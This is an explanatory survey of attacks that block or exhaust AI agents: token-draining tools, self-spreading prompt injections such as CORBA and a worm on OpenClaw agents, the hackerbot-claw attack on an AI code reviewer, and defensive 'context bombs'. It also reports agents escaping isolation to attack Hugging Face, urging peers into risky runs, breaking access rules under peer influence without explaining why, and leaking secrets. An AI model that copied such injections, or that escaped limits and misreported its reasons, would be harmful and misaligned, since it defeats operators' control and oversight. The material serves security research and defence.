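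The factor of 14,293 is the least informative about cost. It compares a whole session with its own first step, so even a normal session can score well above 1. In the example at the start of this section, the normal 5-turn job would score 6 and the 50-turn job 172.5, although the longer job used only 29 times as many tokens. The sessions in the study also began with a message of 2 to 10 tokens, so the denominator could be very small. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, which is still 136 times the $0.025 cost of the most expensive normal session, though only nine normal sessions had a price.

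The same experiments show why starting small helps the attacker. A single enormous result can end the session before the agent has reread it many times. When a malicious tool returned padded results to Llama 3.3 70B from the start, all nine sessions ended within two turns, and the average factor was 23. When the tool began with small, ordinary-looking results and enlarged them later, the average was 386.

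### From a high bill to a locked account

Most of these attacks cost the victim less than a dollar or two per task, which few businesses would notice. They can do more harm by using up an allowance that other work depends on.

Suppose a company's plan covers 2 million tokens a day. Claude read about 61,000 tokens per normal request in the OpenClaw tests, so the plan would cover about 33 normal requests, but only 7 under the weakest attack. If the malicious skill runs on a schedule overnight, it could use up the allowance before anyone starts work, and the provider would then reject requests that don't involve the skill.

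Rate limits can cause a shorter interruption. Providers commonly limit how many tokens an account can use per minute, and an agent that rereads a huge context on every turn can use most of that allowance. The company's other agents then have to wait. If they retry immediately after each rejection, they may prolong the delay.

A token budget for each session protects the rest of the account but can prevent the task from finishing. Suppose the operator ends any session that has read 500,000 tokens. The normal 5-turn job needs only 60,000. The 50-turn job passes the limit on its 24th turn, and if the tool was going to release its result on the 50th, the user gets no answer. The attacker has then caused an outage, and the victim still pays a moderate amount.

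Some spending controls cut off access. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes payment services that reject an agent's requests once its wallet is empty, and a setting in Amazon's Bedrock service that automatically revokes access when spending crosses a threshold. An attacker who triggers such a control suspends the victim's service, perhaps until somebody restores it. This risk follows from how the controls work, but there is little evidence of it in practice. Dong and colleagues warn that their attack could exhaust a user's quota, but they measured tokens, prices and delays, and kept their own spending within safe limits.

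### Why a correct answer hides the attack

A user who gets the right headlines has no obvious reason to ask how the agent found them. Automatic monitors can miss the problem too. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and ran two safety classifiers on full records of the runs. Each method flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The classifiers are designed to detect dangerous content, but these records showed an agent following a tool's tedious procedure.

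How much the user sees depends on the program they use. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show every tool call, including the filler, while a text terminal may show only short progress notes. Their skill exploited this by telling the agent to display friendly messages while it worked. A scheduled job may show nothing. Delay is also a clue, but a weak one, because a user could easily blame it on a slow service. In two of the recorded runs, the attack added 24 seconds for DeepSeek and 56 seconds for Gemini.

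Usage records provide the surest evidence of an attack, but even there it can look like an accident. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, found that harmless requests readily led them to start background processes with no stopping condition. Khan collected 63 reports of agents overspending in real projects with no attacker involved. In one, a user lost about $2,150. Retry loops were the largest group in the wider catalogue. Khan searched for projects with such complaints, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is. But an operator who finds an unexpected bill has good reason to suspect a bug first, especially if the tool responsible has always given the right answer.

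## Blocking that spreads between agents

The malicious tools and skills described so far affect only the agents that use them. But many systems divide a job among several agents, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input. If an injected prompt makes each agent pass it on, it can disable agents that never opened the attacker's document.

### How a text copies itself

Suppose one agent reads incoming documents, a second summarises them and a third writes a report. The software puts the first agent's output into the second's context, then the second's output into the third's. In some systems every agent sees the whole shared history, while in others each agent sees only what the previous one sent.

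A document could tell the agent reading it to output a useless phrase. The summariser would then receive that phrase, but it could still do its own job or report that it had nothing to summarise. If the document instead told the reading agent to pass on an instruction to output the phrase, the attack would reach the summariser and stop there. To spread further, the injected text has to make each agent output all of it, including the instruction to copy it.

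In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested injected text with and without a self-copying instruction on lines of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They planted the text in emails, PDFs and web pages, and aimed for theft, scams and false content, not blocking. When agents saw only part of the history, text without the copying instruction rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying text did get past it, but succeeded about 20% less often than when agents shared the whole history. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at ignoring the text, but copied it more accurately when it obeyed.

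Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town whose agents chatted in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The injected text reached everyone in a town of 10 after about 5 turns and in a town of 50 after about 11. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from a language model, so a copy did no harm unless the receiving agent retrieved it. The text included a request for the highest score, and without that request the infection died out within a few turns.

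In Morris-II, another early experiment, text in an email made an AI assistant copy that text into the emails it wrote. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), assistants using Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the text and carried out the task in it nearly 100% of the time over 20 hops, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The assistants worked on a closed collection of old emails, not a public email system.

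### CORBA: a useless reply that spreads

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) used self-copying text to block agents in *CORBA*, short for Contagious Recursive Blocking Attacks. They represent a group of agents as a graph

T = (A, E)

where A is the set of agents and E is the set of links between them. A link from one agent to another means that the first can send the second information or instructions.

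A blocked agent gives only the useless response the attacker wanted, turn after turn. If b(t) is agent b's response at time t and R is the useless response, then b is blocked from time t₀ if

b(t) = R for every t ≥ t₀

In CORBA, the agent's response, R, repeats the attacker's text. R goes back to the agent, which reads the text again on its next turn and stays blocked. R also goes to each neighbour, which reads the text, becomes blocked and sends it on to its own neighbours.

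Zhou and colleagues claim that this eventually blocks every agent that messages from the entry agent can reach, directly or through others. They argue that the blocking reaches the entry agent's neighbours after one step and an agent d links away after d steps. Agents with no path from the entry agent are safe.

This follows only if every agent always obeys the text and copies it well enough for the next agent to obey it too. Real models sometimes ignore an instruction or shorten it, so experiments are needed to test whether the claim holds in practice.

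Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. They used four models, all now old, and groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents that shared their chat history. In each of ten runs per setting, they put the attack text directly into one randomly chosen agent, and the agents passed it on from there. The comparison attack adapted the looping instruction from *Breaking Agents* so that the agent also asked the others to loop, but the attack did not tell them to copy the whole text.

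The table shows the average percentage of agents blocked, with CORBA first and the comparison attack second.

| Framework and model | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 100 | 84 / 80 | 79 / 52 |
| AutoGen, GPT-4 | 77 / 70 | 86 / 72 | 66 / 41 |
| AutoGen, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 / 87 | 22 / 74 | 30 / 31 |
| AutoGen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 / 73 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 44 |
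| Camel, GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 100 | 98 / 90 | 92 / 64 |
| Camel, GPT-4 | 90 / 87 | 88 / 74 | 76 / 53 |
| Camel, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67 / 77 | 60 / 68 | 36 / 39 |
| Camel, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70 / 73 | 76 / 72 | 54 / 53 |

CORBA blocked more agents in 14 of the 24 settings, fewer in 8, and the same number in 2. Its advantage was clearest with ten agents on GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it blocked fewer agents in all six settings, though by only one percentage point with ten agents in AutoGen. With five agents in AutoGen, it blocked 22%, or about one agent in five, so the text can hardly have spread beyond the agent that received it first.

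Every agent in these tests could see the shared history, so CORBA would have blocked all of them if agents always obeyed it. It blocked every agent only in the three-agent groups on GPT-4o-mini, where the comparison attack did too.

Zhou and colleagues also say that CORBA wastes computing resources. This is plausible, because if ten blocked agents each send their reply to all the others, every turn produces 90 deliveries of useless text. But they report the share of agents blocked and the number of turns it took, not token use or cost.

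### Why the shape of the network matters

A second set of tests used five network shapes: a chain, a ring, a star, a tree and a random network. In a chain, each agent is linked to the next, and a ring is a chain whose two ends are also linked. In a star, one central agent, the hub, is linked to all the others. The table gives the range of results across the same four models.

| Shape | Blocked by CORBA | Turns to reach peak | Blocked by comparison attack |
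|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 | 72–82% |
| Ring | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 | 47–57% |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 | 43–45% |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 | 37–52% |
| Random | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 | 32–57% |

Here CORBA performed best with every model, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and every network shape. Copying the whole attack text matters much more when some agents can't read the original, which is consistent with what Lee and Tiwari found.

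Distance explains much of the difference between a star and a chain. Suppose the text has a 0.9 chance of passing each link, tries each link once, and enters a ten-agent chain at one end. To reach the far end, it must pass nine links:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

In a ten-agent star, a text that enters at one of the outer agents needs only two links to reach another, one to the hub and one from it:

0.9² = 0.81

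On average, the text would block about 6.5 of the ten agents in the chain and 8.4 in the star. The star is riskier in this example, but its hub is an obvious place for a check, because the attack stops at the first agent if the hub ignores the text.

CORBA's loop back to the sender changes this calculation, because a blocked agent sends the text again on every turn. If each attempt is independent, three attempts raise the chance of passing a link from 0.9 to 0.999, and the chance of reaching the far end of the chain to 99%. But if an agent ignores the text because it recognises it as an attack, it will probably ignore the next copy too. The claim that every reachable agent is eventually blocked therefore depends on whether the attempts are independent.

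The share of blocked agents is also a poor measure of the damage. If the hub of a star network of ten agents is blocked, only 10% of the agents have failed, but the other nine can't coordinate and the job stops. If one of several interchangeable outer agents is blocked instead, the hub may be able to give its work to another.

The agents' roles also affect how well an attack works. An, Li and colleagues (2026) retested CORBA in *ACIArena*, keeping the network's shape fixed and giving the agents different standing instructions, such as to check facts, solve maths problems or review code. An attack that almost always worked with one set of instructions could be largely ineffective with another. Zhou and colleagues' ranking of network shapes may therefore not apply to agents with other roles.

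The same study includes an attack that makes a refusal spread. The attacker inserts a false security alert into a message between agents, stating that the user is malicious and telling the recipient to refuse all further work and send only warnings to the others. With one malicious or compromised agent, this and other attacks meant to disrupt the group's work reduced AutoGen's success on programming tasks from 51% to 4% when it ran on GPT-4o-mini. In *Camel*, success fell only from 14% to 8%, but the low starting rate limited how far it could fall.

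Other research gives no simple rule about which network shape is safest. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) found that its defence blocked 97.4% of attacks in a mesh, where agents have many direct links, and a smaller share in chains and rings. The extra links that help a text spread may also give a defence more chances to catch it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also found no design that was always safer, though it studied whether groups of agents would carry out a malicious user's requests, not how attacks spread between agents.

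### Newer models can still block each other

There is little evidence on how CORBA works on recent models. An and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model, and say that cost kept them from testing GPT-5 and Gemini 3. However, in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) used two Claude and two GPT models released after CORBA to test a different way of making agents block each other.

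The Telephone Loop attack needs two web pages and no self-copying text. In tests, a user asked a group of agents to read reviews before buying a product.

1. The shopping agent followed a link to the attacker's review site, which asked for the agent's role and said that an agent with a second role must help verify it.
2. The shopping agent delegated this to the research agent, which opened the attacker's second site.
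3. That site said that the shopping agent had an unfinished survey, and told the research agent to hand the task back.
4. The shopping agent received a new task while it was still waiting for the research agent to finish the old one. The software could not match the tool calls with their results, and the whole run crashed.

A single agent is immune to the attack because it has no other agent to delegate to. Each model ran the task 36 times, with extra security instructions or an added planning step in some runs. The attack crashed 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 warned about the suspicious request in 92% of its runs and never opened the second site. But without the extra security instructions, it disclosed its role to the first site every time, which could help an attacker write a more convincing second page.

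The crash depended partly on CrewAI, the framework that connected the agents. A framework that detected circular delegation could reject the second task and keep running. But the results show that some fairly recent models readily pass a pointless task back and forth when they read an official-sounding reason to do so on a website.

### A worm in working agent software

Telephone Loop disables a group of agents without spreading beyond it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on spread in *AgentWorm*, which *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites by its original title, *ClawWorm*. They tested a worm on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the *Clawdrain* experiments, without changing OpenClaw's code.

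OpenClaw agents can join shared chat channels, and each has a file of standing instructions that it can edit itself. The software loads this file at the start of every session. The worm uses all of this to spread:

1. An infected agent posts a message that asks another agent to open a link, install a skill or copy some instructions.
2. If the other agent complies, it adds the worm to its own standing instructions.
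3. At its next session, it runs the attacker's command.
4. Another added rule makes it post the worm when it replies in a shared channel, where more agents can read it.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the worm and infected the first agent themselves. Infected agents then delivered the worm to other agents and wrote follow-up messages to persuade any target that did not comply right away. The researchers tried all three kinds of message with three harmful commands and five models, in 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the worm, ran the command and passed the worm on.

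The worm succeeded in 63% of trials overall, from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. It succeeded most often through malicious skills, at 82%, compared with 55% for instructions sent directly and 51% for links. An adapted version succeeded 57% of the time on Hermes Agent, a separately developed system with a security scanner.

The worm also spread beyond its first target. In chains of up to five hops, each hop succeeded 96% of the time when the worm was passed on as a skill, 86% as a web link, and 74% as copied text. The rate for copied text was lower because the models reworded it, making the instructions vaguer with each copy. At those rates, the worm would have a 69% chance of reaching the end of a ten-agent chain as a skill, but only 7% as copied text. These chains ran on Minimax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect, so the worm would probably spread less reliably through most of the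 other models.

In these trials, the worm succeeded 54% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 on the first attempt and 78% within three. If attempts were independent, three would have succeeded about 90% of the time. On GLM-5, success rose only from 48% to 56%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 86%. Some failures are random, but many are consistent, so sending the text repeatedly is much less effective than CORBA's claim requires.

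### Spreading and disabling are separate

One of the worm's three commands was meant to use up computing power and tokens. Trials with this command succeeded 62% of the time, about as often as trials with the other two. A trial counted as a success if a log file showed that the command had run, and the test did not measure whether the agent or its computer became unusable. So although the experiment is good evidence that a worm can deliver such a command, it is weak evidence that the command would disable anything.

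An agent can also spread the worm without being harmed by it. When Zhang and colleagues stopped agents on four of the models from running unapproved commands, the harmful command never ran, but 75% of the agents still saved the worm and 70% passed it on, nearly as many as before. The researchers call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". An operator who looks only for agents that have stopped working would miss them.

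CORBA can't spread while leaving agents working normally, because the message that spreads is also the useless reply that blocks the agent. This makes the attack simple but conspicuous, and an operator who notices an agent repeating itself can disconnect that agent. A worm that let agents work normally for a while before disabling them would have more time to spread, though none of these experiments tested one.

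Zhang and colleagues estimate that the worm could infect about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents, even if owners cleaned up 5% of infections in each round of contact. They assume that every agent has five active contacts per round and that the worm succeeds as often as it did in the laboratory. The test agents all ran on one computer and communicated through a simulated chat channel. The researchers acknowledge that in real channels, other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice the strange requests, and some owners would have changed the default settings.

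*Agents of Chaos* describes a less controlled but more realistic test. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that shared chat channels and ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The paper reports unsafe practices that spread between agents and, as a separate failure, denial-of-service conditions. An attempt to broadcast a prompt injection to the agents failed because they recognised it as a policy violation.

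## Cases in which the attacker is itself an AI

In the experiments on worms and blocking, agents passed on attacks that people had designed. In the strict case, an AI would disable another AI on its own initiative. An incident comes closer to this if an AI chose the target, if an AI wrote the harmful text, or if the victim lost any capability.

Humans planned most of the attacks described so far. ThinkTrap's search program wrote its own compute-intensive prompts, but researchers chose the models it attacked. The Hades malware spread by itself, but there is no sign that an AI directed it. A human volunteer posted the text that stopped the agent on Wikipedia.

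### The hackerbot-claw attacks

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven open-source projects, including ones run by Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reconstructs the attacks mainly from GitHub's records. The account's profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. According to its README, it scanned public projects for 47 known patterns of weakness, confirmed the ones it found, and then exploited them.

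The projects all used GitHub Actions, a service that can run jobs automatically when somebody proposes a change. Some of these jobs can access the project's secret keys even when a stranger proposes the change, which is dangerous if the job also runs anything the stranger supplied. In three projects, the bot added a command to a file that the job would run. In three others, it hid the command in the name of a file or branch (a separate version of the code), and the job pasted that name into a command line without checking it.

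These are ordinary software flaws, and exploiting them doesn't involve a language model reading anything. The bot's code definitely ran in three projects and probably in two more. In another project, the hidden command started but failed because of an encoding error. One of the successful attacks took six attempts over 18 hours.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security flaws. The bot stole a key from one of Trivy's automated jobs, and 19 minutes later someone used the key to deface the project's README with a message that presented the theft as a favour. According to Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, the attacker also used the key to hide the project from the public, replace it with an empty one and upload a suspicious file to a marketplace for code-editor extensions. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft,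 DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports that the attacker deleted 178 releases. Aqua soon restored the project and its latest version, but restoring older downloads took longer. The attack caused a serious loss of availability, but Trivy is a conventional program, not an AI.

Only one of the seven attacks was aimed at an AI. The ambient-code project had an automatic code reviewer that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and read a file of project instructions before each review. The bot proposed a change that replaced this file with instructions to add a line to the project's README, publish the edit and post a comment approving the proposal. A second proposal disguised similar instructions as the project's review policy.

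The reviewer recognised both as prompt injections, ignored them and posted warnings not to merge the changes. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The reviewer had no permission to edit files, but it could post comments, so it could have posted the false approval if the injection had worked.

InfoQ calls this the first documented attack by one AI on another. The bot tried to hijack the reviewer because it needed a working reviewer to publish the edit and approve the change. It could probably have stopped the reviewer instead by putting Anthropic's test string in the same file, since the string still worked that week. The project still lost its reviewer, because somebody disabled the automatic job after the attack.

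It is also uncertain how far the bot acted on its own. GitHub's records show what the account did, but not whether a person or the bot decided to do it. The range of techniques and the repeated attempts are consistent with an autonomous agent, but a person with a coding assistant and some scripts could have produced the same record. The claims about the model and its autonomy come from the account itself, and whoever controlled the cryptocurrency wallets had a reason to make the bot look impressive.

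### Agents told to stop or occupy each other

*Agents of Chaos* includes a case in which one agent tried to shut down another. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server it managed, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added holidays with special rules, including "Agents' Security Test Day", when Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

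When the researcher reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash wrote an email to another agent, Flux, to get it to shut down. The paper does not report that Flux shut down. Ash wrote the harmful text, but a person supplied the goal and prompted Ash to act on it. Ash also shared the link to the constitution with other agents without being told to, which could have given the researcher influence over them too.

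In another test, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages and end every reply with a new question. The exchange lasted at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the input to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for one ordinary request in the *Clawdrain* tests. Flux also set up a background job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

An earlier exchange between agents did more damage, but only because of a misunderstanding. Their owner thought they were stuck in an endless loop, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

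People caused the study's clearest outages. One researcher overwhelmed an email server by sending more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. Another confronted Ash about a real privacy breach and dismissed each remedy it offered as inadequate. Ash made larger and larger concessions, such as deleting researchers' names from its memory files, and eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users.

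The agents also rarely scheduled their own work without explicit instructions, although their software allowed it, and usually asked their owners what to do next. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, though the researchers saw no change after fixing them.

### Agents that talked others into risking their runs

Five months later, agents at OpenAI needed far less prompting. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hacking test that OpenAI gave to tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. This was impossible for many of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging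 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

Some of their experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them to take the risk. On 9 July, for example, several agents wanted to find out how to reset their working environment. Agent 62370 encouraged agent 53927 to try a method that might crash it permanently. Agent 53927 announced the experiment and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and within minutes other agents were warning each other not to repeat it.

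The experiment very probably caused the crash, but METR did not prove this. The message from 62370 was worded as a reply, so 53927 may have offered to do the test before anyone urged it to.

Other agents applied more pressure. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to delay it. Another agent told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though METR could not confirm this. Before a similar experiment, a coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the agent agreed.

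The argument that these agents had nothing to lose was wrong, because they could have passed by submitting flags they had calculated. They had worked out how to do this without breaking into the programs, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag this way. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the mistaken belief spread through the message board, and some agents gave up runs they could have passed. There is no sign that the recruiters knew this.

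Messages could also stop an agent from doing harm. One agent asked the others for permission to email a researcher from a hacked account. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

All of this comes from an unusual group of agents. About 95% ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations. They might be less willing to take risks for a stranger's agent. METR also used AI agents to search more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that these search agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents in the transcripts coordinated.

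### Argument and example

One of the OpenAI agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking it too. We can't tell from a single comment like this whether the peers made a difference. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a controlled experiment in which Check Point, the security company that analysed Skynet, tested whether peers influence an agent's behaviour.

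The tested agent worked in a simulated finance team. It had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open, so it could obey the rule only by saying it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read messages from ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers had written these messages in advance, which let them repeat each version hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. They counted how often the agent opened the folder.

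| What the teammates did | Opened the folder | Baseline in the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One agreed to obey the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four agreed to obey the rule, then broke it | 74% | 44% |
| Eight agreed to obey the rule, then broke it | 98% | 44% |

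Direct persuasion therefore made the agent more likely to obey the rule, while seeing teammates change their minds made it much more likely to break it. These teammates gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to follow them. Laurmaa suggests that the agent treated a change of mind as new information, whereas an argument for breaking the rule was easier to recognise as pressure.

After at least one teammate had changed its mind, the agent broke the rule more than 400 times and never cited a teammate as the reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. The teammates' behaviour may have made that message more believable. An investigator who read only this agent's explanations would miss the cause.

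@IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, a Japanese news report on the experiment, cautions that it used one model in one scenario. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario so the agent would break the rule about half the time, which made it easy to influence in either direction. They measured rule-breaking, not loss of service, so it remains unclear whether an agent also gives up on a task when its teammates announce they have given up. If it does, an attacker could disable it without giving it any instruction.

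Direct requests work on some models. The research company AE Studio asked coding agents to repair a faulty program while keeping a secret key safe. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but demanded the key and required newcomers to run an untrusted script. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, the coding agents gave up the key in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while cheaper models leaked the most. This difference between models may partly explain why argument failed in Check Point's experiment, which used a leading model.

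### No confirmed strict case

The table applies the three questions to the cases in which one AI sent text to another.

| Case | Did an AI choose the target? | Did an AI write the text? | Did the victim lose capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackerbot-claw and the code reviewer | Yes, by the bot's own account | Probably | Not from the injected text |
| Ash's email to Flux | No | Yes | None reported |
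| The exchange between Ash and Flux | No | Yes, after a person set it up | Some tokens |
| Agents 62370 and 53927 | Yes | Yes | Very probably, because its run ended |

The last case comes closest to an attack, but few people would call it one. Agent 62370 mentioned the risk, 53927 accepted it, and both were working towards the same goal. It would be a much clearer case if 62370 had concealed the danger or wanted 53927 to fail.

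Agents can also obstruct each other without injected text. In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, computationalphilosopher describes a team in which one agent kept altering its teammates' code. The others wrote programs to restore the code, but work that depended on it remained blocked. By contrast, *Peer preservation in LLMs* found that some models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown.

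None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an AI disabling someone else's AI on its own initiative. AE Studio's test, one of the closest recent examples in the news, involved theft and hijacking. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because operators can easily mistake such an attack for an ordinary fault, as the Wikipedia case showed. Even operators who find the harmful text usually can't tell whether a person or an AI decided to plant it.

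## Using the same attack to stop AI intruders

An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems has to read files, stored passwords and error messages to decide what to do next. The company controls much of that text, so defenders can use prompt injection against the intruder.

### Decoys that raise an alarm

Security teams have long planted fake passwords, files and servers that no employee has a reason to touch. If somebody uses one, the team gets an alert. These decoys are called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas.

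Tracebit, which sells canaries, tested whether they catch AI intruders. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises 951 simulated attacks by ten leading models on an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access, which gives full control of the account. In 95.9% of the successful attacks, a canary raised the alarm first, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

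Eight minutes gives a person little time to notice an alert, work out what is happening and lock the intruder out. Cox (2026) adds in *Context bombs* that agents did much less serious damage when their prompts warned them about possible decoys. Defenders can leave text where an intruding agent will read it, even though they don't write its prompt.

### Mantis, an early counterattack

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, tried this with a program called Mantis. It adds fake services to the computer it protects, such as a file server that accepts anonymous visitors or a login page with an obvious flaw. Mantis sends the injected text only after an agent has broken into one of these, so an innocent visitor is unlikely to receive it. The researchers also found that an agent was easier to steer once its attack seemed to be making progress.

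The text served as either a counterstrike or a tarpit. The counterstrike made the agent run a command that gave the defender remote control of the attacker's computer. The tarpit sent the agent to search a fake file system that produced new folders whenever the agent opened one.

Three open-source hacking agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three practice machines, with ten attempts for each combination. The researchers chose machines that were very easy to hack, because an agent that quickly finds a real weakness is harder to divert. The agents succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts without Mantis and in less than 3% with it. Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of attacks. Its failures usually occurred when an agent made mistakes in attacking the decoy, gave up and turned to another service.

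No agent in the tarpit tried to turn back. Pasquini and colleagues could raise the attacker's bill by listing thousands of folders at each level, because the agent had to process the whole list. The attacker paid the most when using an agent that kept resending its recent results to the model, and little when using one that cut off long inputs.

Those models are now old. The counterstrike is also legally risky because it breaks into somebody else's computer, and a careful attacker can run the agent on an isolated machine with nothing worth taking. Later work relied less on injected text. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) describes 15 techniques, most of which don't use prompt injection. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in its tests.

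### How a context bomb works

Mantis gave the intruder new instructions. A context bomb, a short planted text, instead makes it refuse by triggering the model's own safeguards, as the Hades malware did to AI scanners. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes what happens when the text is in a canary:

1. The intruder gets into the account and asks for a list of its stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.
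2. It opens them, including a decoy whose value is the context bomb.
3. Opening the decoy sends the defender an alert.
4. The text enters the agent's context, and the model or its provider refuses to continue.

The Indian Express quotes Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, on why the refusals persist: "Once they get that into their context they are going to keep refusing."

Tracebit looked for subjects other than hacking that safeguards block, because an agent that has already broken in is plainly willing to hack. Text about dangerous biology reliably stopped the two Western models it tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chinese text about politically sensitive subjects worked best on the three Chinese models, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One example in Schneier's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) is a reference to the man who faced the tanks during the 1989 Tiananmen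 Square protests.

The subjects differ because the companies are trying to prevent different things. Tracebit used the Chinese models through Chinese providers, so some of the refusals may have come from a provider's filter rather than the model. Its illustration of a DeepSeek run shows the service returning an error about risky content. An attacker who ran a downloaded copy of the same model would avoid such a filter.

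Many texts that caused a refusal on their own failed in the middle of an attack. A 100-token text is half of a 200-token prompt. But an intruder may already have 40,000 tokens of commands and results in its context when it finds the text, so the text is only 0.25% of what the model reads. A much longer text would stand out more, but Tracebit wanted one that would fit in a password field or a database column.

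Tracebit built a program to find texts that still worked. It planted candidate texts in a small simulated AWS account and gave agents routine maintenance jobs there. It discarded most and tried the rest in a full-scale test. Adding ordinary injection tricks, such as false urgency, often helped, although the best trick varied between models.

### Tracebit's July 2026 experiment

The full-scale test used an AWS account of about 300 resources, designed to look like a company's working systems. Tracebit left ten attack paths open, including one that let an agent collect stray passwords and another that let it rewrite a permission rule to make itself an administrator. Each agent started with a key that gave it few permissions. It was prompted to act as a red teamer, a hired tester who plays the attacker, and to do as much as it could without destroying anything.

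Tracebit did some runs in an account without decoys. In the others, it added a single decoy secret containing a context bomb suited to the model. It never told the agents about decoys. The table shows the share of runs in which the agents succeeded. "Complete compromise" means administrator access plus a lasting way back into the account.

| Model | Measure | No context bomb | Context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
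| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack path | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Complete compromise | 36% | 1% |
| All five | Any attack path | 91% | 15% |

The average number of attack paths completed per run fell from 1.53 to 0.16. The most serious attacks declined the most, because an agent usually has to explore widely before it can take over an account, and it is likely to open the decoy while exploring. Less serious attacks sometimes succeeded before the agent opened the decoy. If the averages give each model equal weight, Opus and GLM must still have completed some attack path in about 20% of their runs with the context bomb in place. Every agent that completed a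 path in these runs also set off the alarm.

Tracebit concludes that the strongest agents "fall the hardest", because Opus and Gemini were the most capable attackers but neither gained administrator access once the text was in place. They probably failed more because their providers' safeguards are strict than because they were more capable.

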